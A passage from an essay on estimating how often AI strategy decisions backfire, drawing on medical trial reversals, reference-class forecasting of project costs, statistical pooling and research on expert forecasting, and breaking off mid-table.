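A large effect also doesn't establish whether another treatment would work better. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* describes a small study of the cancer drug dostarlimab in which the first 12 patients' rectal tumours all disappeared and none had surgery. Hardly anyone would attribute that to chance, but it doesn't show how long these patients will live compared with patients who have the standard treatment.

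### Evidence without randomization

Observational studies fall between dramatic effects and randomized trials as a form of evidence. They compare people who received a treatment in ordinary care with people who did not. If these studies usually agreed with trials, judgments based on them would need a smaller discount than judgments based on experience and theory.

The latest Cochrane comparison of randomized trials and observational studies is fairly reassuring. In *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) collected 47 reviews comparing the two and used 34 in the main analysis. They divided the effect in the trials by the effect in the observational studies, so a ratio of 1 means the two agree. The pooled ratio was 1.08, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.15. For a bad outcome such as death, if observational studies found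 that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, trials would on average find a cut of about 14%. A gap of that size would reverse the direction of only very weak effects.

But an average can hide disagreements about direction. Suppose observational studies find that one treatment multiplies the risk of death by 0.8 and another by 1.25, while trials find 1.25 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Dividing each trial result by the observational one gives ratios of 1.56 and 0.64, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale such analyses use. The pooled ratio would show perfect agreement even though the observational studies got the direction wrong both times. Toews and colleagues also set out to count how often the two kinds of study pointed in opposite directions, but their main ratio doesn't measure this. In 23 of the 34 reviews, the two agreed on average. The results varied considerably between reviews,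 and Toews and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

Beating-heart bypass surgery shows how much a single case can differ from the average. Surgeons returned to the technique in the 1990s, when observational studies linked it to better early results, but one of the later trials found more deaths after five years. Such cases do not prove that randomization makes results unpredictable. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) criticises an earlier Cochrane review for a similar inference. That review found no average difference between well and poorly randomized trials, and concluded that good randomization changes results in an unpredictable direction. Howick and Mebius object that no average result could have counted against this claim.

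### Where AI strategy judgments stand

Nobody can try a merger of AGI projects on a small scale first, so criticism is the only screening it gets. In the formula above, a filter that barely distinguishes good ideas from bad ones has an *s*/*f* close to 1 and hardly changes the odds. Success rates from large medical trials are therefore probably too high for AI strategy.

On the other hand, a reversal rate from medical practices that were tested because people doubted them is likely to be too high for the many AI strategy judgments that hardly anyone disputes. For example, hardly anyone disputes that a company should protect its most capable models from thieves. The rate is a closer match for the merger, which Forethought's researchers find hard to decide.

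Equipoise has no counterpart here either. An ethics board lets doctors run a trial when experts are uncertain, but a legislator is most likely to vote for a merger when she is sure, so the even split in Djulbegovic's trials doesn't describe her position. She is closer to the people who made the parachute claims, who were also confident and saw no need for a test. Trials clearly supported fewer than half of the parachute claims they tested.

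She can't appeal to a large, fast effect. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how predictable they are without treatment, and put a possible future event, such as a stroke, at the unpredictable end. An AI catastrophe is that kind of event. Suppose a merger cut its probability tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The probability of seeing no catastrophe would be 99% with the merger and 90% without it, so seeing none would be only 1.1 times as likely if the merger had worked as if it had done nothing. Doctors overcome this problem by counting strokes in thousands of patients, but she has only one merger to observe.

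## How a rate can be carried to a new field

A legislator who has only one merger to observe must borrow an error rate from cases others have observed. Planners do something similar when they budget for roads and railways, using reference-class forecasting to predict a new project's outcome from the results of similar past projects. This method predicts construction costs well enough that governments require it, and the reasons it works there indicate what a borrowed rate would need in order to work in AI strategy.

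### Forecasting from similar cases

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguish information about the case itself, such as the plot of a new novel, from information about the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. They argue that people rely mainly on the first kind, even when they have little of it, and therefore underestimate how long their projects will take. For example, a building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak storms. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high.

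Kahneman had made the mistake himself. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in 2003. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his first estimate.

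Kahneman and Tversky propose a correction in five steps. Take a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a book. She first chooses a reference class, such as books on the same topic, and then finds the distribution of sales in that class, which average 4,000 copies. Third, she makes an intuitive estimate for this book, say 12,000. Fourth, she assesses how well her estimates predict sales. If she could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough measure of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Finally, she moves her estimate towards the class average by that factor:

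4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

If her impressions had no predictive value, the factor would be zero and she should forecast 4,000 for every book. Similarly, someone with no demonstrated ability to predict the effects of AI policies should stay close to the average for the class, if a suitable class exists.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for public works, and the British government adopted it in 2004. Of the 172 completed projects in his class for roads, half had cost overruns of no more than about 15%, and 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, without having to guess what will go wrong. A motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

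The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament instead added 57%, the figure for rail projects, and got £400 million. They could challenge the promoters' careful-looking estimate without finding a mistake in it.

In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) tested whether the requirement had improved British forecasts. Before the requirement, large public projects had cost an average of 38% more than planned. For 39 transport projects approved afterwards, the average overrun was 5%. Park also compared these with 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. British planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners had aimed for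 a 70% chance, and 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

This is good evidence, though not from a randomized trial. The 38% comes from an earlier study of 50 procurement projects, so the two British groups may differ in other ways besides how planners made the forecasts. Park could include only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst. The method greatly reduced the average error, but individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

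### Why it works for construction costs

Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reviews reference-class forecasting for the British transport ministry. It concludes that the method outperforms others only if the new project resembles the class, the projects are large enough and the class contains enough of them. Twenty to thirty similar projects are enough to be useful. The consultancy supplies such forecasts, so it has an interest in a favourable verdict, but these conditions limit where its forecasts can be used.

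The analysts could also check whether past projects were similar enough to belong in the class. They had data on 5,294 completed jobs from Britain's rail network but left them out of the class for new railways because most were small maintenance and enhancement jobs, with a median cost of £650,000. For AI strategy, nobody has the outcome data needed to decide whether a group of past decisions belongs in the class.

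Estimates can be unstable even for a well-measured class of projects. Flyvbjerg's 2004 figures, based on 46 rail projects, implied a median overrun of 40%. The 2020 update covered 355 rail projects and had a median of 19%. For roads, the median hardly changed, from 15% to 16%, but the 80th percentile rose from 32% to 47%.

Construction overruns are also easier to measure, because a planner needs only the estimate and the final bill, not knowledge of what would have happened if the government had not built the road. Whether an action helped or harmed depends on what would have happened without it. A reference class of AI policies would therefore require a counterfactual for every past policy in it, as well as for the new one.

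Kahneman and Tversky give one reason to think that a rate might carry between very different fields. Percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across unrelated technologies than the costs themselves, because the overruns reflect how realistic the planners were. Wrong-sign rates also don't depend on a field's units. A heart drug has little in common with a merger of AGI projects, but in both cases someone believed that an action would help. A medical rate is relevant to AI if it mainly reflects how people form such beliefs, but is of little use if it mainly reflects how the body responds to drugs.

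They also acknowledge that the method has limits. Some prediction problems, such as when leukaemia will be cured, are "essentially unique". In long-term forecasting, directly relevant data are always missing because the relevant distribution lies in the future. They suggest starting from present data and adjusting for the trend, so the forecast depends on the forecaster's view of the trend. Flyvbjerg adds that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to advanced AI. He replies that most projects are new only to the people who undertake them, as when a city builds its first tram. This helps the legislator with the part of her plan that resembles an ordinary government reorganisation, but not with the part that depends on AGI.

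### One decision in several classes

Suppose a foundation pays for a campaign to tighten export controls on AI chips because its director believes that tighter controls would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The grant is a philanthropic bet, and the controls would be a policy intervention, a technology regulation and an arms-race measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong-sign rate is 4% for philanthropic bets, 10% for policy interventions, 20% for technology regulations and 40% for arms-race measures. The director needs one probability, but each of these descriptions gives a different one.

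Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it as the problem that arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. If one class lay inside the other, the director could use the narrower one. Hans Reichenbach recommended this in 1949, provided the narrower class has reliable statistics. The grant's narrowest class, philanthropic campaigns for arms-race regulation of AI chips, has few members and no measured outcomes.

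The choice of class can also hide what the rate means. Most philanthropic bets may do little harm because they have little effect. If one campaign in ten succeeds and 40% of successful campaigns lead to harmful controls, then 4% of campaigns do harm, 6% do good and 90% change nothing. A director who saw only the 4% might think the grant was almost certainly beneficial. If the gain and the loss from the controls are equally large, the grant's expected value is 0.06 − 0.04, or 2% of the gain she hopes for, before the cost of the campaign. The rates for philanthropic bets and arms-race measures are compatible, but only the first includes failed campaigns.

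The director can treat her probability as only a degree of belief and choose any number she likes, but if she wants the record of past cases to support that number, she has to say which cases. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the reference class problem affect every major interpretation of probability, including the one that treats it as degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that what matters is which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

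Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 500 patients, with one giving each a 20% chance of readmission and the other 60%. Those patients form a class of their own. If 290 of them return to hospital, the first model is clearly wrong and its owners can correct it. Two models therefore can't both remain well supported while they disagree widely about many patients. A single prediction can't be tested this way. They also point out that a theory about which class matters most has to be checked against data, so the director can't settle the question by arguing that arms races are the class that matters most.

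### The dispute over the "outside view"

People who discuss the future of AI often call a forecast from past cases the "outside view" and a forecast from the details of the case the "inside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo recommends that they stop using both terms. He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he came to think that the term had lost its original meaning, roughly reference-class forecasting, and now covered a collection of loosely related habits.

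His list of outside views includes extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to a large group of people, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

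Kokotajlo mainly objects that these habits seem credible because of their association with reference-class forecasting. Someone who moves an estimate away from X because people are biased towards X has chosen the size of the adjustment by intuition, whereas construction planners base theirs on completed projects. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has a smaller sample and weaker similarities. He thinks an outside view of an AGI takeoff, a rapid transition to very powerful AI, would need past takeoffs to draw on. His post opens with the claim that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen a takeoff, which he thinks is backwards.

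A defender can reply that forecasters without experience of an event also lack a tested model of how it works. A poor reference class may then be better than a detailed story that nobody has checked. Many people also still find the distinction useful as a reminder to look for patterns in past cases before they reason about mechanisms. Kokotajlo thinks every tool on his lists is sometimes appropriate, and he wants people to name the one they are using.

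He is right about the labels, and they matter for the argument from medicine. A doctor who applies the reversal rate for established treatments to another established treatment is making a reference-class forecast, while someone who applies it to a merger of AGI projects is drawing an analogy. One simple test for an analogy is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Medical practices vary widely, but all of them act on patients whom researchers can count. Construction forecasts succeeded with new projects of the same kind as the old ones, so their success doesn't show that an analogy between fields will be accurate.

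### Exchangeability and partial pooling

Statisticians call cases that belong together exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand gives reason to expect one to differ from the others in a particular direction. Exchangeable cases can still have very different outcomes. Two roads may overrun by 5% and 60%, but a planner who knows only that both are roads has no reason to expect either to overrun more. If she learns that one crosses a swamp, they are no longer exchangeable for her.

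The argument from medicine to AI can use this assumption in a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, an AI strategy judgment is exchangeable with the medical judgments that trials tested, so the medical rate applies directly. That is hard to defend, because people form and check the two kinds of judgment so differently. In the weak form, AI strategy as a field is exchangeable with other fields. Medicine, crime prevention, software and AI strategy each have their own wrong-sign rate, and the rate for AI strategy could be higher or lower than the others.

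The weak form permits partial pooling, in which a statistician estimates a field's rate partly from its own data and partly from the average of all the fields. The weight on the field's own data is

*w* = *b* / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the variance of the true rates between fields and *c* is the variance that chance adds to the field's own measured rate. The estimate is the average plus *w* times the distance between the field's own rate and the average. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales has the same form. A field with thousands of trials has a small *c*, so its estimate stays close to its own data. AI strategy has no trials, so *w* is zero. Its estimate is the average of the other fields, with an uncertainty at least as large as the differences between them.

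### An example with invented rates

Suppose five fields have wrong-sign rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 35%. These numbers are invented because the published figures for harm measure different things, but they are spread roughly as widely as the published ones.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so the resulting interval can't include a rate below 0% or above 100%. The five rates become −2.94, −2.20, −1.73, −1.10 and −0.62. Their mean is −1.72 and their standard deviation is 0.91.

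A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the rate of a sixth field 95% of the time, if that field is exchangeable with the five and rates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. Five fields give a poor estimate of the spread, so the calculation uses a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a multiplier of 2.78 where a known spread would allow 1.96. The interval is

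−1.72 ± 2.78 × 0.91 × √(1 + 1/5) = −1.72 ± 2.77.

The prediction interval for a new field, converted back to probabilities, runs from about 1% to 74%, centred near 15%. A confidence interval for the typical rate across fields would be much narrower, from about 5% to 36%. Anyone applying a rate to AI strategy needs the wider interval, because AI strategy is a single field and may be far from typical.

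More trials within the five fields would hardly narrow the interval. If each rate came from 200 trials, chance would account for only about 6% of the variance between the measured rates. Even with this noise removed completely, the interval would still run from about 1% to 73%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from real differences between fields, and researchers can't learn how far AI strategy differs from medicine by running more medical trials.

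More fields would help, as the table shows for the same mean and standard deviation.

| Number of fields with known rates | 95% prediction interval for a new field |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% to 74% |
| 10 | 2% to 61% |
| 20 | 2% to 56% |
| Unlimited | 3% to 52% |

Adding more fields improves the estimates of the average and the spread, but it doesn't make the fields more alike, so the interval never becomes narrower than the one in the last row. Using fields with more similar rates would narrow the interval more. If the standard deviation were half as large, five fields would give an interval of 4% to 42%.

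Someone who must make a single choice now, with fixed stakes, needs the average of the rates the new field might have, and the width of the interval matters less. Here the average is about 20%, somewhat above the centre because the interval extends further up than down. If the gain and the loss are equal, an action with a 20% chance of having the opposite effect is worth 60% of its hoped-for value.

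The width does matter for how firmly to hold that 20%. Suppose the sixth field ran ten trials and four of them found harm. Its own rate would be 40%, and partial pooling would give those ten trials about two thirds of the weight, more than the other five fields combined, for an estimate of 30%. Even a little direct evidence about AI strategy judgments would therefore be more useful than a more exact count of medical reversals.

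The example also assumes exchangeability, which is doubtful for AI strategy. The five fields have known rates because people in them can measure outcomes, which people who make AI strategy judgments usually can't do. If mistakes survive longer where nobody measures outcomes, we should expect a higher rate in AI strategy, and the interval is too low. A statistician would normally adjust for this by estimating how the rate changes with the quality of measurement, but there are no data for fields with almost no measurement, so the estimate would have to be extrapolated. With only five fields, adding even one such factor also leaves three degrees of freedom and raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 3.18.

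### When the causes are shared

Exchangeability concerns what people know about the cases. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a second approach, the theory of transportability, which is based on what causes the result. It covers when researchers can use an experiment in one population to work out an effect in another. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark each point where the two populations may differ. They then use mathematical rules to determine whether the old experiment, combined with observations of the new population, is enough to work out the effect there.

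In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average those effects using New York's ages:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*).

The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if everyone receives treatment *x*. On the right, *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability found in Los Angeles for people of age *z*, and *P*\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. The sum runs over all ages.

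The same reasoning can show what it would take to carry a wrong-sign rate from medicine to AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that medical judgments have the wrong sign 30% of the time when they rely on a stand-in for the real outcome, as with the extra heartbeats, and 5% of the time when they don't. If 40% of medical judgments rely on a stand-in, the overall medical rate is 15%. If 90% of AI strategy judgments do, the rate for AI is

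0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%.

Copying the medical rate unchanged would have given a figure little more than half as large. But the calculation assumes that reliance on a stand-in is the only relevant difference between the fields. The 30% and the 5% have to be the same in both, and nobody can check this for AI. The method also fails for any kind of judgment that medicine lacks, because there is no medical rate to reweight.

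The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a related point about social policy, which is that a cause usually works only together with other conditions. She calls these support factors, much as a match needs oxygen to burn. In the 1980s, a large randomized trial in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, with disappointing results. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that California lacked conditions that Tennessee had, including enough qualified teachers and classrooms. The Tennessee trial was sound, but it couldn't show whether California had those conditions.

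A reversal rate also has causes and support factors. The table compares several causes of medical reversals with the situation in AI strategy.

| Cause of medical reversals | Medical example | Does AI strategy share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors judged success by a stand-in for the real outcome | Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats | Yes. A lead over China or a smaller number of AI projects is a stand-in for safety |
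| A plausible mechanism left out other effects | Stockings that injured stroke patients' legs | Yes. A merger could reduce racing but concentrate power |
| No doctor could see the harm in individual patients | Two extra deaths among fifty patients | Yes, and more severely, because there may be only one case |
| Interested companies promoted the practice | Heart drugs | Partly. AI companies take part in debates about policies that affect them |
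| Studies without randomization compared unlike patients | Hormone therapy after menopause | Rarely. Most judgments have no such study behind them |
| The alternative was already good | Knee surgery compared with physical therapy | Unclear. The alternative is often an untested status quo |
| A trial was too small to detect a modest benefit | Possibly breast screening for women in their forties | No. This is a feature of trials, not of the judgments |

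The first three rows support the argument from medicine, because they describe ways capable people become confident in a harmful action, and these apply at least as strongly to AI strategy. The fifth row usually puts AI strategists at a disadvantage. A flawed comparison of patients can mislead doctors, but it is usually still better evidence than none. AI strategists have no such studies and have to rely on theory and historical analogy instead.

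The causes in the last two rows produce null results, which is a reason not to apply the medical reversal rate to AI policy. If AI policies tend to have large effects in one direction or the other, fewer of them will resemble the hip protectors, and the medical mix of null results and harm won't apply. Applying the rate would also require knowing how much of it each cause explains, and the published counts give only totals for practices that failed, not broken down by cause.

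Another problem is that people who recommend an action may not believe in it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) separates honest optimism from deliberate misstatement as causes of bad forecasts. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than its published budget. According to the architect's son, politicians published only an eighth of the real budget to get the project approved, and the true overrun was about 100%. If he is right, the larger figure mostly measures how far the politicians understated the cost. A wrong-sign rate for AI would have the same defect if it included commitments that companies announced for public relations and never expected to help.

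AI strategy decisions can turn out to be wrong because a rival reacts to them. China might respond to a merger of Western AI projects by merging its own, and export controls could lead the target country to build its own chip industry. The medical trials contain no such reactions, so no adjustment of their reversal rates can account for them. Evidence about strategic reactions would have to come from arms races, sanctions and trade restrictions, where researchers can rarely observe what would have happened otherwise.

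## What AI strategists estimate, and how good judgment is without feedback

Some people who work on AI strategy have publicly estimated how likely they are to be doing harm. Because there are no trials of AI strategy decisions, these estimates are the closest thing to a wrong-sign rate from inside the field.

### What people in the field say about their own work

In the July 2025 interview with Karnofsky, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether someone on a well-defined AI safety project could be reasonably confident of doing good. He offered 60/40 and 51/49 as possible odds of a positive effect versus a neutral or harmful one. He said people had talked a lot about 51/49 ten years earlier, because so much would happen between an action and its final effect.

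Karnofsky replied that people have only somewhat more clarity now. Many enter the field to improve the next several billion years, and he thinks anyone confident of doing that is wrong. Even research on making AI systems do what people intend could backfire, for example by drawing effort away from a better approach.

Over billions of years, 51/49 odds seemed realistic to Wiblin. He gave research on alignment and security odds of about 60/40 that people looking back in 20, 30 or 50 years will think it was for the best. He added that most of this work will probably make no difference, so the 60/40 applies only to work that has an effect.

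Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller, but said that most people don't go into AI for a small-scope impact. For the size of impact that motivates them, he thinks the odds are "worse than 51/49". He expects people to always overestimate how robustly good their actions are. He said the odds will get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is tiny, as people learn about more considerations.

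He doesn't think this problem is unique to AI. Bed nets protect children from malaria, but he said that if someone judged them by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they do more good than harm would also be "very close to 50/50". Every medical practice would be in doubt by that standard, but trials count deaths or fractures over months or years. Wiblin's 60/40 is therefore easier to compare with a medical rate than Karnofsky's 51/49, though its horizon of 20 to 50 years is still much longer than most trials.

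Wiblin also objected that 51/49 seemed harsh for the field as a whole, because doubling the number of people working on every kind of AI safety project would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky accepted this, because a larger sample has less noise. Suppose each project is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm, and that their outcomes are independent. The chance that the helpful projects outnumber the harmful ones is about 54% with 100 projects, 73% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. But people in a small field share assumptions, so their mistakes may coincide. If the correlation between any two projects is even 0.01, the chance stays below about 58% however many projects there are.

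Karnofsky still considers AI probably the most important cause to work on, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude", because it is so uncertain whether the work will help or harm. If a project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only 2% of what it would be if success were certain. Its stakes would therefore have to be 50 times as large to match a project that is sure to help. With odds of 60% to 40%, they would have to be five times as large.

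Jesse Clifton drew a more drastic conclusion from similar doubts. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on reducing s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he said he was stepping down because he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of such work. Being clueless in this sense means having no adequate grounds to say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. Clifton took a part-time job leading grantmaking on animal welfare, which he thought was more likely to be justified, though he wasn't confident that it escaped the same problem. He also stayed at the centre part-time, mainly to help with the handover.

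The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a view similar to Clifton's, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors wrote that they took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue. Clifton's resignation shows how seriously he took the doubt, but not that people who study the question come to agree with him.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 forum post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, cites both men. It opens with the claim, identified in a footnote as a paraphrase, that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. Karnofsky gave no such figure, and when Wiblin introduced the odds, he grouped neutral results with harmful ones.

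All of these estimates are opinions, since nobody reached them by counting AI projects that helped and projects that did harm. A commenter on the post pointed out that a small ε is very hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 200 decisions known to have helped or done harm to distinguish 60/40 from a coin toss, and nearly 20,000 to distinguish 51/49 from one. No strategist has that much experience, so Karnofsky's number can only summarise how he weighs the arguments.

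### When intuition deserves trust

An opinion can still be good evidence if the person has the right experience. Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied its successes among firefighters and others who make decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

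The first condition is a regular environment, with stable relationships between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their results over time.

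Confidence does not substitute for either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each candidate.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and each new case made him look more skilful.

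Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity", meaning that it is fairly regular, and say that the environment for long-term political forecasts has almost no validity. This seems to support the argument that if doctors made mistakes despite having feedback, AI strategists, who have almost no feedback, must make more.

But the same doctor can be skilled at one task and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. When a doctor diagnoses an infection, test results soon show whether she was right. When she prescribes a drug that slightly changes the risk of death, she may never find out. Many of the practices that trials overturned involved the second kind of judgment, on which doctors often had little useful feedback, so the argument starts from a false contrast. Like the typhoid doctor, the cardiologists who prescribed the heart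 drugs tested in CAST got misleading feedback, because the monitor seemed to confirm that the treatment was working.

The table applies the two conditions to tasks in both fields. The ratings are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Task | Regular environment? | Chance to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a common infection | Yes | Yes, from tests and from how patients respond |
| Judging whether a drug slightly lowers the risk of death | Fairly | Poor without a trial |
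| Predicting whether an AI bill will pass | Partly | Some, from earlier bills |
| Judging whether the bill will make the long-run outcome better | Unknown | Almost none |

Strategists do get feedback on tasks like the third. A lobbyist who has helped pass three bills has probably learned something about passing bills, but not whether the bills did any good. Brinkman calls this problem "hidden failure". A project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse. Success with funders may also strengthen the founders' belief that the project helps. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar pattern among intelligence analysts, whose success with short-term questions makes them overconfident about long-term ones.

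Their conditions apply to intuition, but people often reach AI strategy judgments through long written arguments. Careful analysis can succeed without practice if it rests on tested theory, as when engineers design a bridge longer than any before it. AI strategists have far less tested theory, and they often need intuition to decide which of several plausible arguments matters most.

Failing both conditions also doesn't make a person reliably wrong. Suppose 30% of serious AI policy proposals would do harm, and a legislator can't tell which. If she supports proposals at random, about 30% of the ones she supports will be harmful. She would do worse only if something pushed her towards the harmful ones, such as misleading feedback or lobbying by companies that benefit from them. A lack of skill therefore moves her wrong-sign rate towards the share of proposals that are harmful, and nobody knows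 that share for AI.

### How well experts forecast without quick feedback

Kahneman and Klein based their pessimism about long-term forecasts on earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better than well-informed amateurs. That work mostly covered forecasts of up to five years. Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

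Tetlock had also asked a few precise questions about the more distant future, and by 2022 he could check the answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 forecasters answered similar questions, as well as 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The study counted forecasters as experts on a topic if they had worked on it professionally, so 15 of the 47 were experts on nuclear weapons and 9 of the 34 in the 1997 group were experts on borders.

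The table gives their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The second row shows the score for always giving the overall frequency of change, which forecasters couldn't have known in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons, experts | Nuclear weapons, others | Borders, experts | Borders, others |
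|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the overall frequency | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Forecasts above 50% for events that did not happen | 15 of 66 (23%) | 37 of 83 (45%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

Expertise improved 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, even though neither group of experts could have had feedback on forecasts that long. Some long-range questions are evidently more predictable than Kahneman and Klein supposed. One plausible reason for the difference is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves visible signs, while a border can change after a sudden war. The legislator's question about merging AGI projects could resemble either case.

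Tetlock and colleagues warn against broad conclusions. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good results to both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

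A good forecasting record may be a poor guide to how well someone judges the risk of catastrophe. In the forecasts of nuclear war, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No attack happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Similarly, an AI strategist who dismisses an unlikely disaster will look accurate until it happens.

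Confidence is separate from accuracy, and someone who is right 60% of the time may do a lot of harm by claiming to be right 90% of the time. Jeffrey Friedman tested whether confidence matched accuracy among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military education programmes (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). The officials made 63,130 judgments about how likely statements were to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

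Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. Almost all (96%) would have scored better by being less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

If the legislator's confidence is equally inflated, her 90% certainty that the merger will help should be 57%. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the merger's expected value would then fall from 80% of that gain to 14%. The same correction would hardly change the view of someone who was only 51% confident to begin with.

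Friedman notes that people put less effort into surveys than into real decisions, and most of his questions were about present facts. He also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Professionals can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, and Friedman's survey can't show whether AI strategists are overconfident in their considered judgments.

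*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

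A follow-up report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups gave these probabilities to the results that AI models later achieved on three tests.

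| Test of AI models | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
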